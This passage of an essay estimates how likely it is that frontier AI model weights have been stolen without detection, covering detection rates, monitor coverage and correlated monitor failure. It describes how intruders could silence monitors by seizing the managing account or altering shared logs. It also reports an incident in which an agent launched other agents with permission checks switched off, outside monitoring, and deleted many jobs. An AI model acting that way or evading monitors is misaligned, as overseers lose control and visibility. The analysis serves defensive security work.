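A developer that doesn't trust a single prior can use a range. If the detection rate is 20% and no theft has been detected, a prior between 5% and 50% gives a probability of theft between 4% and 44%. With a detection rate of 90%, the same priors give 0.5% to 9%. When detection is weak, people who start with very different priors will still disagree widely, and the sceptic is right that the answer is then mostly opinion.

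The detection rate is less of a guess than the prior probability of theft, because a developer can measure it for at least some kinds of theft by staging them. The developer could publish that rate and let readers supply their own prior. This would be more useful than a single probability of theft, which readers can't adjust if they disagree with the developer about how determined its attackers are.

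### From a monitor's score to a detection rate

A monitor's test score is usually higher than the detection rate that belongs in the formula. For a theft to be detected, the monitor has to cover the place where it happens, the monitor has to raise an alarm, and someone has to recognise what the alarm means. If the chances of these three things are 90%, 90% and 80%, the detection rate is about 65% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

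Anthropic published figures for several of these steps in February 2026, though for a monitor with a different purpose, an AI supervisor that checks whether the company's own coding agents are misbehaving. In one test, it caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. In daily use, it ran on at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and read the earlier steps of the task each time. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A filter removed common false alarms, another program summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the supervisor but not the filter, so the 91% doesn't measure how many attacks would have reached the researcher.

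Coverage can be much lower than 10%. According to ai.rud.is, the sampling rates in the August report go down to 0.2% for some internal traffic and 0.02% for the rest. If an intruder's activity leaves 100 records and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of all records, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of the intruder's. A developer can do better by checking every record of access to its weights, since few people and programs should be opening those files.

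### Monitors that fail together

Suppose a developer has two monitors, and each catches 80% of thefts in tests. If they fail independently, a thief would get past both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they would catch 96% of thefts.

But a capable intruder may be able to silence both monitors at once, for example by taking over the account that manages them or altering the log that both read. If half of capable intruders can do this, the monitors miss all of that half and 4% of the other half, or 52% of capable intruders. Tests wouldn't reveal this problem unless the testers also tried to silence the monitors.

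Adding a third monitor of the same kind hardly helps. If it also catches 80% of thefts in tests and the same intruders can silence it, the share of thefts missed falls only from 52% to 50.4%. A much weaker monitor that these intruders can't silence would help more. If it caught 40% of all thefts regardless of what the other two did, the share missed would fall to about 31%.

Two safeguards can also fail together by accident. ai.rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and the monitoring didn't cover those either. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic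 thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. Someone copying weights through the same gap would not have deleted any jobs, so staff might never have noticed.

Evidence is most likely to be independent when it comes from people and systems the intruder can't access, such as a cloud provider's traffic records, logs that a separate team keeps on separate machines, and outsiders who hear of a theft. The Next Web reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who were using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Outside sources can still share a weakness. If a state steals the weights and keeps its copy secret, neither a market search nor a tip-off will reveal the theft.

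### How exposure builds up

The chance of an unnoticed theft grows for as long as the weights exist. If the chance is 1% each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed theft in *n* months is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 11% after one year, 21% after two and 30% after three.

The risks in different months may not be independent. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the defences have a serious hole, with a monthly risk of 10% if they do and zero if they don't. The risk in the first month is still 1%, but the total after two years is about 9% instead of 21%. It grows more slowly because most of the uncertainty is about whether the hole exists. A developer in this position should focus on looking for the hole.

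The monthly risk can also change suddenly. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three security researchers in India found a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum in July 2026. They tried to exploit it with Claude Opus 4.8 and failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day the researchers could get into the ChatGPT accounts of some forum users. The attack took less than three days, and one of them estimated that it would have taken him two to three months without AI. The researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme and the attack didn't involve model weights, but an estimate of what a team of three could do to OpenAI would have been out of date within a day.

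A monthly theft risk of 1% adds up to 21% over two years, or 30% if the monthly risk rises to 2% in the second year. A claim that nobody has stolen the weights therefore needs a date, and the developer has to renew it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar point about safety cases in general. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. The paper criticises work on frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy, and warns of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality for approving whatever the company has already decided.

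Publishing a new report doesn't reduce the risk that has already built up. If the chance of theft is 1% a month, the total chance that the weights have been stolen rises by about six percentage points over six months, and a new report that only repeats that the developer's defences are good doesn't change that. To bring the total down, the developer needs new evidence about the past. For example, if the total has reached 21% and investigators search the old records in a way that would reveal 70% of such thefts, finding nothing lowers it to about 8%.

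An old theft has had longer to be discovered than a recent one, so the evidence is weakest for the most recent months. Published dwell times don't show how much the passage of time helps, because they leave out intruders nobody found.

### Ways to write the premise

In an April 2026 letter, US senators asked AI companies whether they believed they could "robustly secure model weights" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). A company could honestly answer yes for criminal gangs but no for states. The premise can therefore be limited to named classes of attacker, as Anthropic does by excluding states and sophisticated insiders from ASL-3.

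Excluding some attackers makes the claim easier to support, but the claim then provides no assurance about them. The developer needs a separate argument for those attackers, such as that they would gain little from the model. The boundaries between the classes of attacker are also becoming less clear. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier but were run by a hacktivist, several individuals seeking money, and a state spy. A claim that covers "criminal gangs" should specify what the gangs can do, including which AI models they have, because the name of the class no longer implies a fixed level of skill.

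Another option is to give theft a probability and include it in the total risk. For example, if the safeguards leave 1% of the possible harm, and there is a 17% chance that a state accounting for 5% of that possible harm has the weights, theft adds 0.85 percentage points and almost doubles the risk. Readers can then see which number matters most, and whether more spending on classifiers or on security would reduce the total faster.

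The drawback of a numerical estimate is that a guess can look like a measurement, and a developer can choose inputs that give an acceptable total. Companies may also be reluctant to publish a 17% chance that a foreign state has their best model. At least one company has avoided numbers altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% on one criterion because its targets for containing its models were not quantitative. The company had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states, without defining the phrase.

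A developer can also assume that its weights have been stolen and argue that the harm would still be limited, as Anthropic does for its ASL-2 models. This argument holds however security fails, and it doesn't need renewing each time the security changes. But the developer has to test the model as a thief would use it, without safeguards and after further training, and fewer models will pass as they become more capable.

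A developer could still make this argument for a strong model if open-weight models were nearly as good at the dangerous ability itself, because theft would then add little. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. That result doesn't show that K3 is as useful as those models for making a pathogen. This version of the argument also covers only marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others have already created. Every developer could make the same argument while the total risk kept rising. In its February report, Anthropic avoids this problem for known weapons by also rating the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own.

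Finally, a developer can list the findings that would make it withdraw the claim. The list could include:

- a read of the weight files that investigators can't explain;
- a staged theft that the monitors miss;
- a gap in the access logs;
- a stranger who offers a genuine piece of the weights;
- a new AI model that is much better at hacking than the one used in the last red-team exercise.

Anthropic has done something similar for jailbreaks. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It said that if they were far more common, it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies. Its February chapter on known weapons also lists assumptions that it monitors, including its classifiers' coverage and its access controls. The list in the public text does not include the assumption that the weights are still secure.

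A list of this kind may force the company to restrict a profitable product over a missing log that turns out to be harmless. If the triggers never cause such false alarms, they are probably too loose to catch a theft. The list is also not enough on its own, since the most worrying thefts may produce none of the findings on it. It works best alongside a claim about named attackers or a probability, because it commits the developer in advance to counting certain findings as evidence against its claim that the weights have not been stolen.

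### What confidence is attainable

Many people who work on AI security think that nobody can now rule out theft by a capable state. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protection against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in the field. Anthropic also thinks that no frontier developer can stop such attackers, although a developer has some interest in saying that its competitors are no better.

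*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, gives a more detailed version of this view. It puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, though some have gone further in places. Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but through the network, whereas SL4 requires limits in the hardware. According to the essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay also says companies are unlikely to close the gap voluntarily, because stronger security makes work harder for their staff, and no government seems likely to compel them.

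In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, first author of the AI Assurance Levels proposal, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that protection is hopeless or not worth the cost. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once and that the strongest can spend enormous sums. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also agrees that companies' current measures will not stop sophisticated states, but he thinks companies could do better by protecting fewer things and sharing the cost.

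He would concentrate on the weights of a few important models. An employee can memorise a research idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, so he expects protecting most such secrets to cost too much. Weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody who uses a model, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. A developer could therefore keep them in a data centre where questions go in and answers come out through a few closely watched cables, and release a copy only if several people approve.

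Brundage also points to valuable things that people have kept safe. Nobody has ever set off a stolen nuclear weapon in San Francisco or New York. The private keys behind secure websites would be worth billions to a thief, but companies routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them every day. He thinks costs would fall as companies gained experience, especially if governments paid for some of the research. One priority is confidential computing, which uses chip features to protect data while a program runs. He says the versions available when he was writing couldn't handle production-size models and hadn't been tested enough.

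The examples show that strong security is compatible with regular use, but weights are harder to protect in two ways. A popular model runs on a great many chips, often in several companies' data centres, so its weights can't stay inside one sealed device as a tiny private key can. Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so a developer can't discover the theft by checking for something missing, as a government that counts its warheads eventually would.

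The two sides disagree less about the present than their conclusions suggest. Brundage describes what companies and governments could build, and the others describe what exists. They agree about the security that exists today, which is what a misuse argument about a model now on sale has to rely on.

His proposal could still let a developer claim more in future. It would reduce *p* by making a successful theft less likely. A data centre with very few exits would also make it easier to keep a complete record of what left, which would raise *d* for thefts over the network. Whether this would be enough against a state depends largely on engineering that nobody has yet proved at full scale, and on how well the people who approve transfers can withstand bribery or threats. The proposal would help only with models that had been inside the data centre from the start. A developer that moved an existing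 model inside would still have to account for every month the weights had spent on ordinary servers.
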